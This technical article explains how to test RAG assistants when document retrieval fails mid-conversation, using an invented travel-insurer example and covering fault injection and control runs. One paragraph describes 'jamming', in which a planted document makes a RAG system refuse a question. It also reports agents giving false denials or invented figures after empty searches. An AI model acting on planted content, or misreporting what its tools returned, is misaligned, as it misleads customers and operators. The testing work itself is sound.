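# Reliability of retrieval-augmented generation when retrieval fails partway through a conversation

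## How retrieval works in a conversation and what it means for it to fail

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search fetches documents for a question, and a language model answers using those documents as well as what it learned in training. Organisations use RAG to build assistants for material that a general model has never seen, or that changes faster than models are retrained, such as policy wordings, price lists and technical manuals. Parametric memory is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. According to *SoK*, a survey of the newer RAG designs (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), developers look beyond parametric memory because it stops at the end of training and because a model that relies on it is prone to invent facts about new or niche subjects.

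Many of these assistants hold conversations, so they may search again for each new question, and any of those searches can fail. Commercial services do fail in this way. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned on its status page that users of its document search might see poorer retrieval. In July 2026, a developer reported in *Intermittent 504 Gateway Timeouts on Vector Store Create and Search APIs* (2026) that searches of OpenAI's document stores kept timing out.

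### From question to answer

In an invented example, a travel insurer's assistant answers customers from the company's policy documents. Partway through a conversation, a customer types, "And the excess if they lose my bag?" The excess is the part of a claim that the customer pays.

Long before that question arrives, the insurer's software has cut the documents into passages and built a searchable index of them. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of conversations with RAG assistants, used passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with some overlap between neighbours. When the question arrives, the system rewrites it, searches the index, ranks the results, and passes the best few passages to the model that writes the answer. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each of these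 steps is easy to see.

The system rewrites the user's message first because a search engine usually receives only the query, and people leave things out in conversation. In an example that Lupart and colleagues take from MTRAG, a user asks who runs Apple and then types just "its address?" A language model reads the conversation and turns those two words into a full question about the address of Apple Inc. The insurer's assistant would search for something like "What is the excess for a lost-baggage claim?"

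The system of Lupart and colleagues searches the whole collection with the rewritten question and keeps the 1,000 best matches. A ranking model scores these one at a time and keeps 20. A larger language model then compares the 20 with each other, using the full conversation, and keeps 10, of which the top five go into the prompt. The slower methods, which need more computation, process only the few passages that the faster ones kept. The second ranking also corrects some of the errors from rewriting, which can drop a condition the user set earlier when it condenses the conversation into one question.

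In the experiments of Katsis and colleagues, the answering model receives the question, the preceding turns, five passages and a set of instructions. In *MTRAG-UN*, a follow-up benchmark that adds banking and telecoms documents, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) instruct the model to ground its response in the documents and to reply "I do not have specific information" if it finds no answer there. Such an instruction is just more text in the prompt, and nothing compares the answer with the passages afterwards unless the operator has built a separate check. The model can write a well-formed sentence about the excess even if none of the five passages mentions it.

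Different faults earlier in the pipeline can look the same at the answering step. The rewriter may have produced a query about delayed baggage when the customer meant lost baggage, the right passage may have ranked sixth and been left out, or the index may have returned nothing relevant. In each case, the prompt lacks the figure the customer wants.

### What a conversation adds

Katsis and colleagues use "turn" to mean one question together with its response. The model itself normally retains nothing between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning the application sends the full conversation history with every request. (A beta feature lets the service, rather than the application, store the history for a short time.) The model therefore receives its own earlier answers as input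 text. The insurer's assistant's reply at turn 4 is part of the input at turns 5 through 8, in the same form whether it was right or wrong.

The contents of the history are a design choice that a tester should establish early. The history may hold the earlier questions, the answers and the material that the system retrieved for them. In MTRAG, however, the model receives only the questions and responses from preceding turns, plus the passages for the current question, so old answers remain without the evidence behind them. Evidence can also be lost when a conversation grows long. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, points out that a model can read only so much text at once, so long conversations may require the application to cut or summarise the history. A summary could easily keep "the excess is £75" and lose the policy clause it came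 from.

The conversation history also affects what the system searches for. Rosenthal and colleagues deliberately collected questions that make no sense without the turns before them, so a rewriter has to use those turns to turn each question into a search query. If the customer then asks, "So what would I get back on £900?", the rewriter has to work out from the history that the question is about lost baggage. If an earlier answer gave the wrong excess, that figure can end up in the new query.

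The description so far has assumed a fixed pipeline, which searches once per question and then answers. An agent is a language model that decides when to call a tool, such as a document search, and acts on the result. In the cycle Mishra and colleagues describe, the model chooses an action, the system adds the result to the model's working memory, and the model uses the enlarged memory to choose again, until it stops and answers. Commercial products work this way too. OpenAI's *File search*, the documentation for its hosted document search, describes a model that decides whether to use the tool. Aleph Alpha's *File Search*, which documents a similar product, states that a turn may involve one search, several, or none.

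Retrieval failure is harder to define when the agent can choose not to search. An outage has no effect on a turn in which the agent never calls the search tool. After the tool recovers, the agent may still not use it because the conversation history already appears to contain the answer.

### Three places an answer can come from

An answer can draw on the passages retrieved at the current turn, on the conversation history, or on parametric memory. The notation of Li and colleagues happens to have a place for each. They write the model's behaviour at turn $t$ as

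$$\pi_\theta(r_t \mid h_t, z_t),$$

the probability of a response $r_t$ given the history $h_t$, which includes the current question, and any auxiliary material $z_t$, such as retrieved evidence. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the trained weights, and so for parametric memory. If retrieval fails, $z_t$ is empty or useless, but $h_t$ and $\theta$ are still there and the model can still produce a response from them.

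A model might tell a customer "The excess for lost baggage is £50", giving the figure from an old policy that the insurer has since replaced. The old policy document may still be in the index, and the search may have returned it. An earlier turn may have quoted it, or the old wording may have been on the public web when the developer gathered the training data. The reply is the same in all three cases, so the customer can't tell from its wording or tone where the figure came from.

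A correct reply does not show that retrieval worked. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026), an evaluation by staff of a company that sells RAG systems, uses the term "grounding violation" for any answer that lacks support in the knowledge base, even if the answer is true. The paper calls the usual mechanism "parametric leakage", which means that the model answers from its training instead of the documents. A score that counts correct answers treats leakage as success whenever the training data were right. A model that scores well on public facts this way may have no reliable training knowledge of an insurer's own terms, which change from year to year.

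Citations name a document for each statement, but the model may not have used that document to write the statement. Aleph Alpha states that citations appear only when the model grounds its answer in retrieved passages. This is a vendor's account of how its product should behave, and research on other systems gives reason for caution. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes post-rationalisation, in which a model arrives at an answer without regard to the documents and then searches them for support. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, distinguish between whether a cited passage supports a sentence and whether the model used that passage to write it. A passage can therefore support a sentence that the model wrote without using it.

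A tester who wants to know where an answer came from therefore needs at least a record of what the search returned. This record may have to be requested, since OpenAI's file search by default supplies the reply and its citations without the search results. The source is also easier to identify if the possible sources disagree. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) asks whether one can observe which source controlled an answer when memory and retrieved evidence conflict. In the insurer's case, the two figures differ, so a reply of £50 shows that the answer drew on the old policy. But if the old figure is in both the index and an earlier turn, the tester cannot tell from the number alone which of them supplied it.

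### The insurer's conversation

The invented conversation has eight turns, the average length of the conversations Rosenthal and colleagues collected from human annotators. Retrieval works for the first three turns, fails at turns 4 and 5, and works again from turn 6. The excess for lost baggage is now £75.

| Turn | The customer asks | Retrieval | Answer under the current policy | Answer with the old excess |
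|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Other questions | Works | – | – |
| 4 | What is the excess for lost baggage? | Fails | £75 | £50 |
| 5 | Another question | Fails | – | – |
| 6 | What would a £900 claim pay? | Works | £825 | £850 |
| 7 | Something unrelated | Works | – | – |
| 8 | What is the excess for lost baggage? | Works | £75 | £50 |

The customer's questions stay the same whatever the assistant replies, which Li and colleagues call a static dialogue. A real customer who read at turn 4 that the assistant could not reach the policy might try again at turn 5 or phone instead. Fixed questions are less realistic, but they let a tester compare two runs turn by turn.

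### Four properties of a mid-conversation failure

A failed turn is a turn at which retrieval does not supply usable evidence for the question asked. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly defines a tool's output as valid if it contains usable data for the particular query, and as a failure otherwise. Because failure depends on the question, a passage on cancelled flights can be good evidence at one turn and a failure at the next, even if the search software works correctly at both. There are many kinds of failure, but four properties determine where each one falls in a conversation.

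The effect of a retrieval failure depends partly on the turn at which it starts. At turn 1, a model without retrieved passages has only the question, its instructions and its parametric memory. By turn 4, the prompt also contains three finished exchanges, which may include a relevant figure, an outdated one, or only confident answers whose style the model can continue. A test that uses single questions therefore covers only failures at turn 1.

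The duration of a failure is best counted in turns, because a ten-minute outage may fall entirely between two of a customer's messages or cover half the conversation. In the insurer's case, the failure lasts two turns. If it had lasted to the end of the conversation, nobody could have observed recovery, which is a return to correct answers once usable evidence is available again. With an agent, a failed call is also different from a failed turn. If the first search at turn 4 times out but a second one succeeds before the model replies, the turn has not failed.

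The failure may also be signalled or unsignalled. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* describes a signalled failure as one that the tool's response reports, for example through a timeout or an HTTP error. An unsignalled failure arrives with a status that looks like success, but the content is empty, cut short, corrupted or otherwise unusable, and the model has to infer the problem from that content. If the search at turn 4 returns the old policy, complete and neatly formatted, the failure is also unsignalled, and the model may have very little to infer it from. The signal must also reach the model. If an application catches a timeout and puts an empty list of passages into the prompt, the failure becomes unsignalled for the model.

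Finally, the effect of a missing fact depends on whether a later turn needs it. At turn 8, the customer asks for the excess directly. Turn 6 requires it for a subtraction, so a wrong excess appears there as £850, and a tester who searches the transcript for "£50" will miss it. Even if the assistant gives the right excess at turn 8, the customer may already have planned around the extra £25. Turn 7 does not require the excess. If the answer to turn 7 is also wrong, but was right in a run without the failure, the missing figure is an unlikely cause, and the tester should first check whether the assistant was still searching.

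## Choosing which retrieval failures to test

No tester can cover every way a search might go wrong, so testers start with a list of plausible failures and cut it down. The table below lists seven, each shown as it could appear to the insurer's assistant at turn 4, when the customer asks for the lost-baggage excess. In the last example, the insurer sells two plans. This customer has the Standard plan, which has a £75 excess, while the Premium plan has a £25 excess.

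| Failure | What the model might receive at turn 4 | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Error or timeout | "Search failed: timed out after 10 seconds" | Signalled |
| Empty result | A success status and an empty list of passages | Unsignalled |
| Truncated result | "The excess for each lost-baggage claim is", and then nothing | Unsignalled |
| Redacted or corrupted value | "The excess for lost baggage is £#5" | Unsignalled |
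| Off-topic passages | Five passages about delayed baggage | Unsignalled |
| Outdated passage | "The excess for lost baggage is £50", from the replaced policy | Unsignalled |
| Ignored filter | "The excess for lost baggage is £25", from the Premium policy, although the search asked for Standard only | Unsignalled |

Some unsignalled failures are easier to detect from the retrieved text than others. A sentence that stops before the number is visibly incomplete, but the Premium passage is complete, current and correct for another customer.

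A truncated result can also be missing whole passages. Elasticsearch, a common search engine, divides an index into parts called shards. According to Elastic's *Search API* documentation for an older release, the engine returns partial results by default if some shards time out or fail, and an operator who prefers an error has to change a setting. If the current baggage policy is on the failed shard, the assistant receives only results from the other shards.

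Search filters also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a wrong option name. A contributor who corrected the documentation of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such assistants, had found that the `filter` option for one database "appeared to do nothing" because the database expected the name `expr`. In a MongoDB forum thread, *Filtering within the retriever by metadata does not work*, the suggested fix was also to use a different option name, `pre_filter`.

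### How the same outage can reach the model in different forms

Suppose the insurer's search service goes down at turn 4. The model usually reaches the service through a tool that makes the call and a framework that runs the tool, and a developer can handle the error in either.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, reports errors in two ways. According to its developer page *Errors*, a tool error returns as an ordinary result with the flag `isError: true`, and the model reads its text. A protocol error goes to the application's code and never reaches the model. A proposal to clarify the standard lists failed calls to outside services as tool errors, and unknown tools and server errors as protocol errors. A search that times out inside the tool should therefore reach the model as a signalled failure. If the server that hosts the tool crashes, what the model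 receives, if anything, depends on the application.

Frameworks add their own defaults for handling errors. LangChain's *ToolNode* documents a component that runs tools for an agent. By default, the component turns an error into a message for the model only if the model supplied invalid arguments. It passes other errors, which would include a search timeout, to the calling code. If that code doesn't catch them, the customer may get no reply. A developer can instead choose to show the model the error details or a fixed sentence. If that sentence were "No documents found", an outage would look like an empty result to the model.

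The software's log may also differ from what the model received. GitLab's *Tool error propagation differs on a per tool basis*, a bug report about the company's agent software, describes a tool that tried to open a merge request (a proposed code change) and got a permission error. The tool's code caught the error and returned it as ordinary text. The framework checked that text against five fixed patterns, found no match, logged a success and went on to the next step, although no merge request existed. A tester should therefore classify a failure by the text that reached the model.

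Faruk and Abdullah (2026), in *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems*, tested what happens when a RAG layer added to an existing program fails. They added RAG to a small web service for articles in three ways. In two in-process designs, the service's own code called the RAG layer while handling a request, either directly or through a small client library. In the "sidecar" design, a separate process copied the articles and offered the AI feature at its own address. Faruk and Abdullah made the RAG layer either return an error immediately or respond two seconds late, and sent ten requests for each combination of design and failure.

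When the RAG layer failed immediately, both in-process designs still answered every request with a success status in about 7 milliseconds, but every response lacked the AI-written field. Monitoring status codes and response times would therefore have missed the failure. The sidecar's AI feature returned an error every time. Under the two-second delay, the in-process designs took about 2.4 seconds, far above the study's 50-millisecond limit, so ordinary response-time monitoring would have caught the problem.

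The 100% figure does not measure how common such code is. One researcher wrote all the variants and wrote the in-process ones to discard errors, and the live test covered only one synthetic application on one machine. The experiment also disabled the whole AI layer, so it does not show what a model would answer if only the search failed and the code hid that failure.

### Services that fail without an error

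Services return some failures without signalling them. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this on live commercial services and then observed what agents did with the results. All four authors list an affiliation with Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services through one interface, and they made the test calls through Monid. The paper discloses this interest.

Their opening example is a search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The search found 28,417 people when it used the service's own term, `vp`, and a comma in the size range. It found none with `vice_president` in place of `vp`, and 160,884 with a hyphen in place of the comma. A search with no size range also found 160,884, which means that the server had discarded the size filter. All of these calls returned a success status.

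To find out how often services make such mistakes possible, the team audited 2,501 public OpenAPI documents, which describe a service and its parameters (the fields a caller can fill in) in a machine-readable format. A document can state a rule for a parameter in a form that software can check, or only in prose. Of the 721,320 parameters, 15.2% had any machine-checkable rule, and 7.5% had a list of allowed values. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one rule appeared only in prose.

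The share of individual parameters with this gap was much smaller. Only 0.3% had allowed values that appeared in prose alone, compared with 2.4% in Monid's own catalogue. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that programs generate many public documents and copy the allowed values automatically, while people who describe tools for agents write the values into a sentence. If that is right, the insurer's hand-written search tool is more likely to have this gap than a typical public service.

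#### Telling an ignored filter from a real result

A single response can't show whether the server applied a filter, so the researchers compared three calls that differed in one parameter. Call $C$ omitted the parameter, call $A$ used a valid value, and call $B$ used an altered version of that value, such as a synonym or a different format. Each call's signature, $\mathrm{sig}(\cdot)$, combined the number of results with a fingerprint of the first five.

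| Outcome of the altered call | Classification |
|---|---|
| The gateway or vendor rejects $B$ | Honest error |
| $\mathrm{sig}(B) = \mathrm{sig}(A)$ | The server understood the altered value |
| $B$ is empty and $A$ is not | Silent empty result |
| $\mathrm{sig}(B) = \mathrm{sig}(C)$ | The server ignored the filter |
| Anything else | The server reinterpreted the value |

The comparison requires a query where the filter changes the results. If $A$ and $C$ match, an ignored filter looks the same as a working one, so the researchers excluded the 42 of 135 parameters where this happened. They excluded another 22 because the service rejected the supposedly valid value. They also ran $C$ twice, since live data can change between calls.

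The insurer's tester can use the same method, but has to compare the passages instead of counting them, because the document search always returns five. The tester should choose a question for which an unfiltered search returns at least one Premium passage.

The team scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. Excluding calls that the server still interpreted correctly, all 111 that broke a machine-checkable rule returned an explicit error. Of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose, 44 failed silently.

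Monid's own validator raised 110 of the 111 honest errors before the request reached the vendor. The result therefore shows that a validator can enforce machine-readable rules, but it provides little evidence of how vendors handle bad values without a validator. The 44 silent failures do reflect vendors' behaviour, because those requests had passed the validator. However, they come from inexpensive, read-only services on one platform, and the team often tried several altered values on the same parameter, so the calls are not fully independent.

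#### What agents did with the empty results

Li, Guo and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary requests, such as finding engineers at US companies. The description of the department parameter gave one example, "executive", of the at least 18 terms the service accepted. The models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. For two other parameters, whose descriptions listed every accepted term, they failed in 9 of 178 attempts.

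In another 192 runs, the agent saw the real response and could search again before it answered. Of these runs, 94 ended with zero rows. The agents tried a different value in 11 of the 94 (12%), which the paper counts as noticing the problem, but none of the 11 recovered. One agent went from "information security" to "security" to "cybersecurity", but the service filed these people under "it". Another removed the filter and received more than 42 million rows.

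In 41% of the 94 runs, the final answer contained the false claim that no such people existed. In 12%, it contained an invented figure, such as 5 to 7 million engineers working at US companies. Most answers included a hedge, but 28% of the runs ended in a false denial without one. A separate model assigned these labels. Each run had only one user request, so the experiment does not show how a false denial affects later turns.

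The insurer's assistant could make a similar mistake with an empty result, concluding that the policy has no excess for lost baggage. The customer would then expect the full £900.

#### The one-line repair

The repair is to put the allowed values into the machine-readable description of the parameter. For the insurer's plan filter, the added line would be:

`"enum": ["standard", "premium"]`

Failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89 when the department parameter had such a list. The list guides what the model writes and also lets a validator reject any other value with a message that gives the allowed ones. The validator is still necessary because the models used values outside the list in 3 of 395 calls. This fix has no effect on outages, old documents or poor ranking.

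An incomplete description can cause a different error. One car-sales service described its condition filter as "used or new" but also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the researchers asked for those cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and got 21 plausible rows of the wrong kind. The three-call comparison misses this error because the call is valid. If the insurer introduced a third plan and forgot to add it to the description, the assistant might search the Standard policy for a customer on the new plan.

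A tester who simulates the search has to add these failures deliberately. As Li, Guo and colleagues point out, a simulated tool behaves as its documentation describes, and no documentation mentions that the server will drop a filter.

### Retrieval quality at later turns

Off-topic passages need no fault at all, and how often they occur can change as a conversation goes on. Alushi, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA*, compared retrieval at successive turns in eight datasets of conversational questions. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank,

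$$\mathrm{MRR@5} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i},$$

where $\mathrm{rank}_i$ is the position of the correct passage for question $i$, and a question contributes zero if that passage is not among the first five.

| Datasets | Retrieval quality as the conversation continues |
|---|---|
| INSCIT, TopiOCQA | Low, and falls steadily |
| CoQA, SQA | Rises |
| QReCC, QuAC | Level until turn 5, then falls |
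| DoQA, Doc2Dial | Roughly level |

Alushi and colleagues attribute the steady falls to large collections and to conversations that switch topic. TopiOCQA has 169,231 passages and changes topic every three or four questions. SQA has only 185 passages, and its conversations break a long question into a series of related ones, so each turn adds useful context. These curves come from one basic search method. The authors do not explain the late drop in QReCC and QuAC.

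Off-topic results are normal on the hardest collections. The basic method averaged 0.08 on INSCIT. A question with a correct passage in the top five scores at least 0.2, so at most 40% of the questions can have had one. A tester who injects a failure into such a system needs to know how often retrieval already fails at each turn. Otherwise, the tester could mistake ordinary search errors at turn 8 for effects of a failure injected at turn 4. The insurer should therefore first measure how often its own search fails at each turn, using some conversations that stay on baggage and some that move between subjects.

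### Failures that someone causes on purpose

An attacker can also cause some of these failures. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) demonstrates "jamming", in which a single planted document makes a RAG system refuse to answer a particular question. The attack worked against several language models, although the documents from its main method were easy to detect. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) classes attacks that trigger refusals as attacks on availability, separate from attacks that plant false answers. Customers may find it hard to tell a jammed question from one the documents don't cover. The risk is small if only the insurer's staff can add material to the index, and larger if the index includes customer reviews or web pages.

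### Picking five or six

Three judgements are enough to shorten the list: how likely a failure is, how much harm it does if the assistant uses the result without checking it, and how easily someone would notice the failure.

Estimates of how likely each failure is should come from the system's own records where possible. Incident reports show outages, search logs show empty results, and running a set of questions with known source passages shows how often the search misses those passages. The *RAG Failure Mode Checklist* from LlamaIndex, which makes RAG software, can suggest causes that the records omit, such as several versions of one document in the index or an index that is only partly built after a software update, but it doesn't give frequencies.

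To assess harm, the tester writes down the answer the customer would get and follows it to the next turn that needs the fact. To assess detection, it helps to consider the model, the operator and the customer separately, since an operator can count timeouts that a customer never hears about. The insurer and the ratings below are invented, and the payout column assumes that the wrong excess carries over to turn 6, where the right answer is £825.

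| Failure | Likelihood | Payout given at turn 6 | Who could notice | Test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error or timeout | Medium | Probably none | Model and operator | Yes |
| Empty result | Medium | £900, if the assistant infers that there is no excess | Operator, by counting empty results | Yes |
| Truncated result | Medium | Varies | Model, if a sentence breaks off | As a sixth |
| Redacted or corrupted value | Low | Varies | Model | No |
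| Off-topic passages | High | Varies with the figure it borrows | Operator, by reading the passages | Yes |
| Outdated passage | High | £850 | Operator, by checking document versions | Yes |
| Ignored filter | Medium | £875 | Operator, by checking which plan each passage covers | Yes |

The outdated passage and the ignored filter come first, because each makes the assistant confidently state the wrong payout, and the customer can't tell that it's wrong. Off-topic passages are included because they are frequent. The timeout does little harm if the assistant reports it, but it is worth testing for comparison with the empty result. The model lacks the same fact in both cases but receives a signal that retrieval failed only with the timeout, so the tester can see what difference the signal makes.

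Truncation deserves the sixth place if the search engine returns partial results by default. The insurer can skip testing the corrupted value because it publishes its policies in full and has little reason to redact them. A hospital or law firm would probably rank that failure near the top, because its systems may remove names and figures before the model receives a document.

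## Injecting a failure at a chosen turn

Once the tester has a list of failures, the next step is fault injection, which means causing one of them on purpose at a known point in a conversation. Waiting for a real failure rarely works. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many faults in communication between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to reproduce on a live system. The tester runs the same conversation with retrieval working throughout (the clean arm) and with a failure at the chosen turn (the faulted arm), then compares the answers.

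### The procedure

The tester first writes the customer's eight messages and records one conversation with working retrieval, to check whether the assistant can answer the questions. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of injected faults in customer-service tasks, tested a model with a fault only on tasks the model had already completed without one. If the insurer's assistant gets the turn 6 payout wrong even when it has the current policy, a wrong payout after a retrieval failure is weak evidence that the failure caused the error.

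The tester should then choose a turn that asks for a fact that has not come up before and that a later turn needs. Turn 4 meets both conditions. Counting the customer's messages is a safer way to locate the turn than counting tool calls. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected one fault per run into multi-turn tasks, aiming for the middle of each task. He halved the number of user turns but used the result to count tool calls, which were more numerous. The median fault therefore occurred at the third call, although the reference solutions had a median of seven calls.

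The injector is a small function that sits between the agent and the retriever and has the same name and parameters as the real search tool. It passes the real result through except at the chosen turn, when it returns a substitute called the payload. If the framework automatically retries failed searches, an injector below the retry code may trigger retries that are hidden from the model. Placing the injector above that code lets it control what the model receives.

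To return an outdated passage, the injector can run the agent's own query on a copy of the old policy documents, so that the passage is genuine and on the right subject. To simulate a timeout, it can return the text that the insurer's software produces when a search times out. The tester also has to decide whether a second search in the same turn succeeds. From turn 6, the injector passes real results again, and the customer asks the remaining questions as written.

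```
recording = run script turns 1-8 with retrieval working
if recording is wrong at turn 4, 6, 7 or 8: stop and fix the test

for arm in [clean, faulted], several times each:
    history = recording of turns 1-3
    for turn in 4 to 8:
        calls = 0
        whenever the agent calls search(query):
            calls = calls + 1
            result = current_policies(query)
            if arm is faulted and turn is 4 or 5:
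                if fault is persistent or calls == 1:
                    result = old_policies(query)
            log arm, turn, calls, query, result
            return result to the agent
        answer = agent's reply to history + script[turn]
        add script[turn] and answer to history
```

Both arms replay the same three recorded exchanges and can differ only from turn 4 onward. The clean arm is then run afresh, because a conversation qualifies for the test only if its original recording was successful. Using that recording as the clean arm would guarantee a perfect result, so ordinary errors in the faulted arm could be mistaken for effects of the injected failure.

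| Turn | The customer asks | Search in the clean arm | Search in the faulted arm | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Other questions | Works (recorded) | Works (same recording) | Shared history |
| 4 | What is the excess for lost baggage? | Current policy | Old policy | The failed turn |
| 5 | Another question | Current policy | Old policy | The failure continues |
| 6 | What would a £900 claim pay? | Current policy | Current policy | Dependent question |
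| 7 | Something unrelated | Current policy | Current policy | Independent question |
| 8 | What is the excess for lost baggage? | Current policy | Current policy | Repeat of turn 4 |

At turn 8, the customer asks for the figure again, which tests whether the assistant corrects it. Because this repeats the question from turn 4, a system that caches search results could return the old passage even after the injector has switched off. The tester should clear the cache before turn 6 and check in the log that the agent received the current policy. Otherwise, a cache problem would look like a failure by the model to recover.

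### A scripted customer or a simulated one

The insurer's fixed questions keep the two arms comparable, but each question has to make sense whatever the assistant replied earlier. "What would a £900 claim pay?" works after a right answer, a wrong answer or an apology. "So with £75 off, what do I get?" would be unsuitable because it gives the assistant the missing figure.

Alternatively, a language model can play the customer and react to each reply, as a real customer would. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn agents, compared reactive users with fixed templates and found evidence that the templates made the test easier, because they stated each piece of information more explicitly.

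However, this test depends on how customers react to a failure, and simulated customers react less realistically when a conversation goes wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The simulators gave more information up front and pushed back less often when an interaction went wrong. A real customer might question a £50 excess that differs from the policy booklet, while a simulated one might accept it.

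The choice of simulator also affects the score. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the user. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of Claude Sonnet in that role. Checks on simulators do not reliably catch such problems. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback. All three evaluation suites it tested missed the change, even though the change altered the agents' scores and ranks.

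The insurer should therefore use a script for the main comparison. A simulated customer is useful in a second experiment on what happens when the customer challenges the answer at turn 4. That experiment needs several simulator models, and its two arms will no longer contain the same questions.

### Replaying a transcript or letting the agent continue

After turn 4, the tester can let the agent write its own replies or give it a finished transcript and ask only for the next answer. Replaying a transcript allows precise changes. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one assistant turn at a time in completed conversations and keeps the user's messages unchanged. The insurer could insert "The excess is £50" at turn 4 and see how that sentence affects the model's answer at turn 6.

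The weakness is that the assistant might never have written that sentence. It might have written "The excess appears to be £50, but please check your policy", which could affect turn 6 differently. Replaying the conversation with a different model adds another problem. *TurnFlow* found that reusing recorded user messages had large effects in both directions, and attributes them to traces of the model from the original conversation.

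A borrowed history can also hide the effect the tester is looking for. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tested each model with a conversation history it had written itself and with one from GPT-5.5. In one task type, models usually did better with the GPT-5.5 history. The paper's explanation is that a model's own intermediate replies are a major source of outdated information. If the same holds for the insurer's assistant, a transcript from a stronger model would make carry-over errors look rarer than they are.

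Researchers disagree about whether borrowed histories change the ranking of models. In the role-playing conversations of *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after a high-quality history and below it after a degraded one. *TurnWise* (2026), which tests general conversation, found that weaker earlier turns changed the scores but usually did not change the ranking. Neither study involved failed retrieval, so testers comparing models should not rely on a shared transcript.

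The schedule above combines the two methods by replaying turns 1 to 3, where nothing has failed yet, and running live from turn 4, so the reply at the failed turn is the assistant's own. The recording should come from the model under test. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing software that chooses between models, similarly has a replay track of 3,996 recorded conversations and a track of live sessions. Replays with an edited turn are most useful later, for finding which turn caused a wrong answer.

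### Why random faults blur the effect of a turn

Some injectors draw a fault at random at every step instead of placing one at a fixed turn. Suppose that the insurer's assistant searches once per turn and that each search fails independently with probability 0.1. The probability that an eight-turn conversation has at least one fault is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^8 = 1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57.$$

About 57% of conversations therefore meet a fault, but these conversations are a mixture.

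| Faults in the conversation | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Exactly one, at any turn | 38% |
| Two or more | 19% |
| Exactly one, at turn 4 | 4.8% |

If the failing turn were left to chance, the tester would have to run about 2,090 conversations to get 100 in which only turn 4 failed. If the tester injects the failure at turn 4, 100 conversations are enough, as long as the agent searches at that turn.

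The mixture also makes later answers hard to interpret. By turn 8, at least one earlier search has failed in 52% of conversations. If the assistant gives the wrong excess at turn 8, the cause could be a fault at that turn, a wrong figure from turn 4 or both. Accuracy would probably fall over the conversation even if the model handled every failure equally well, because later turns come after more failures.

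An agent's own behaviour also affects how many faults it meets. An agent that searches twice per turn makes 16 calls, which raises its chance of meeting at least one fault to 81%. It may then score lower than an agent that searches once per turn, even if it handles each fault better.

Random faults are still useful for estimating how many conversations will go wrong in total when an operator knows the approximate failure rate, such as one search in ten. Injecting a failure at a fixed turn is better for finding out how that failure affects the rest of a conversation.

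### Faults that clear and faults that persist

A transient fault disappears when the agent tries again, while a persistent fault affects every search until the tester restores retrieval. *When Tools Fail* (2026) describes a transient fault in which a date-conversion tool returned an error only on the first call. One model called the tool again and finished the task. Another stopped after the error and left the later steps incomplete.

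However, an assistant that always repeats the search would pass a test with only transient faults. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which adds tool failures to existing benchmarks, points out that indiscriminate retrying can look robust if the fault disappears on the next call. The tester would not learn from such a test what the assistant tells a customer when retrying no longer helps.

Whether the injected failure persists across retries should depend on its real cause. A timeout can clear within seconds, so the test should include one version in which only the first call at turn 4 fails and another in which every call fails. An outdated policy stays in the index until someone replaces it, so the injector should return it every time the agent repeats the query.

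### Control runs

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so one clean run is a poor standard of comparison. Kraishan ran six models on 24 tasks and found that two runs without any fault left the software in the same final state in 63.3% of cases. After a timeout, agreement was 59.6%, a difference Kraishan could not distinguish from ordinary variation. If Kraishan had assumed that clean runs always agree, the timeout would have appeared to ruin 40% of runs. Agreement also varied by model, from 84.4% for one Claude model to 41.7% for three others.

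The insurer should therefore do as many clean runs as faulted runs. If the assistant gives the right payout at turn 6 in 18 of 20 clean runs and 11 of 20 faulted runs, the fault caused an estimated seven wrong answers. Some of the nine wrong answers in the faulted runs would have occurred anyway.

A second control tests whether the model can state the excess from training alone. The tester removes the search tool, asks for the excess and instructs the model to give its best guess. Without that instruction, an assistant restricted to answering from documents would decline, even if it had learned the figure in training. Returning an empty search result instead of removing the tool may suggest to the model that the policy has no excess. If the model answers £50 in this control, the old policy was probably in its training data, so a £50 answer at turn 4 doesn't prove that the injected passage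 was the source.

The injector needs its own check before either arm runs. Kraishan's self-test confirmed on every task that clean runs never received a fault, that each fault fired exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that corrupted values kept their data type. It also confirmed that the same inputs produced the same fault each time.

### How existing tools do it

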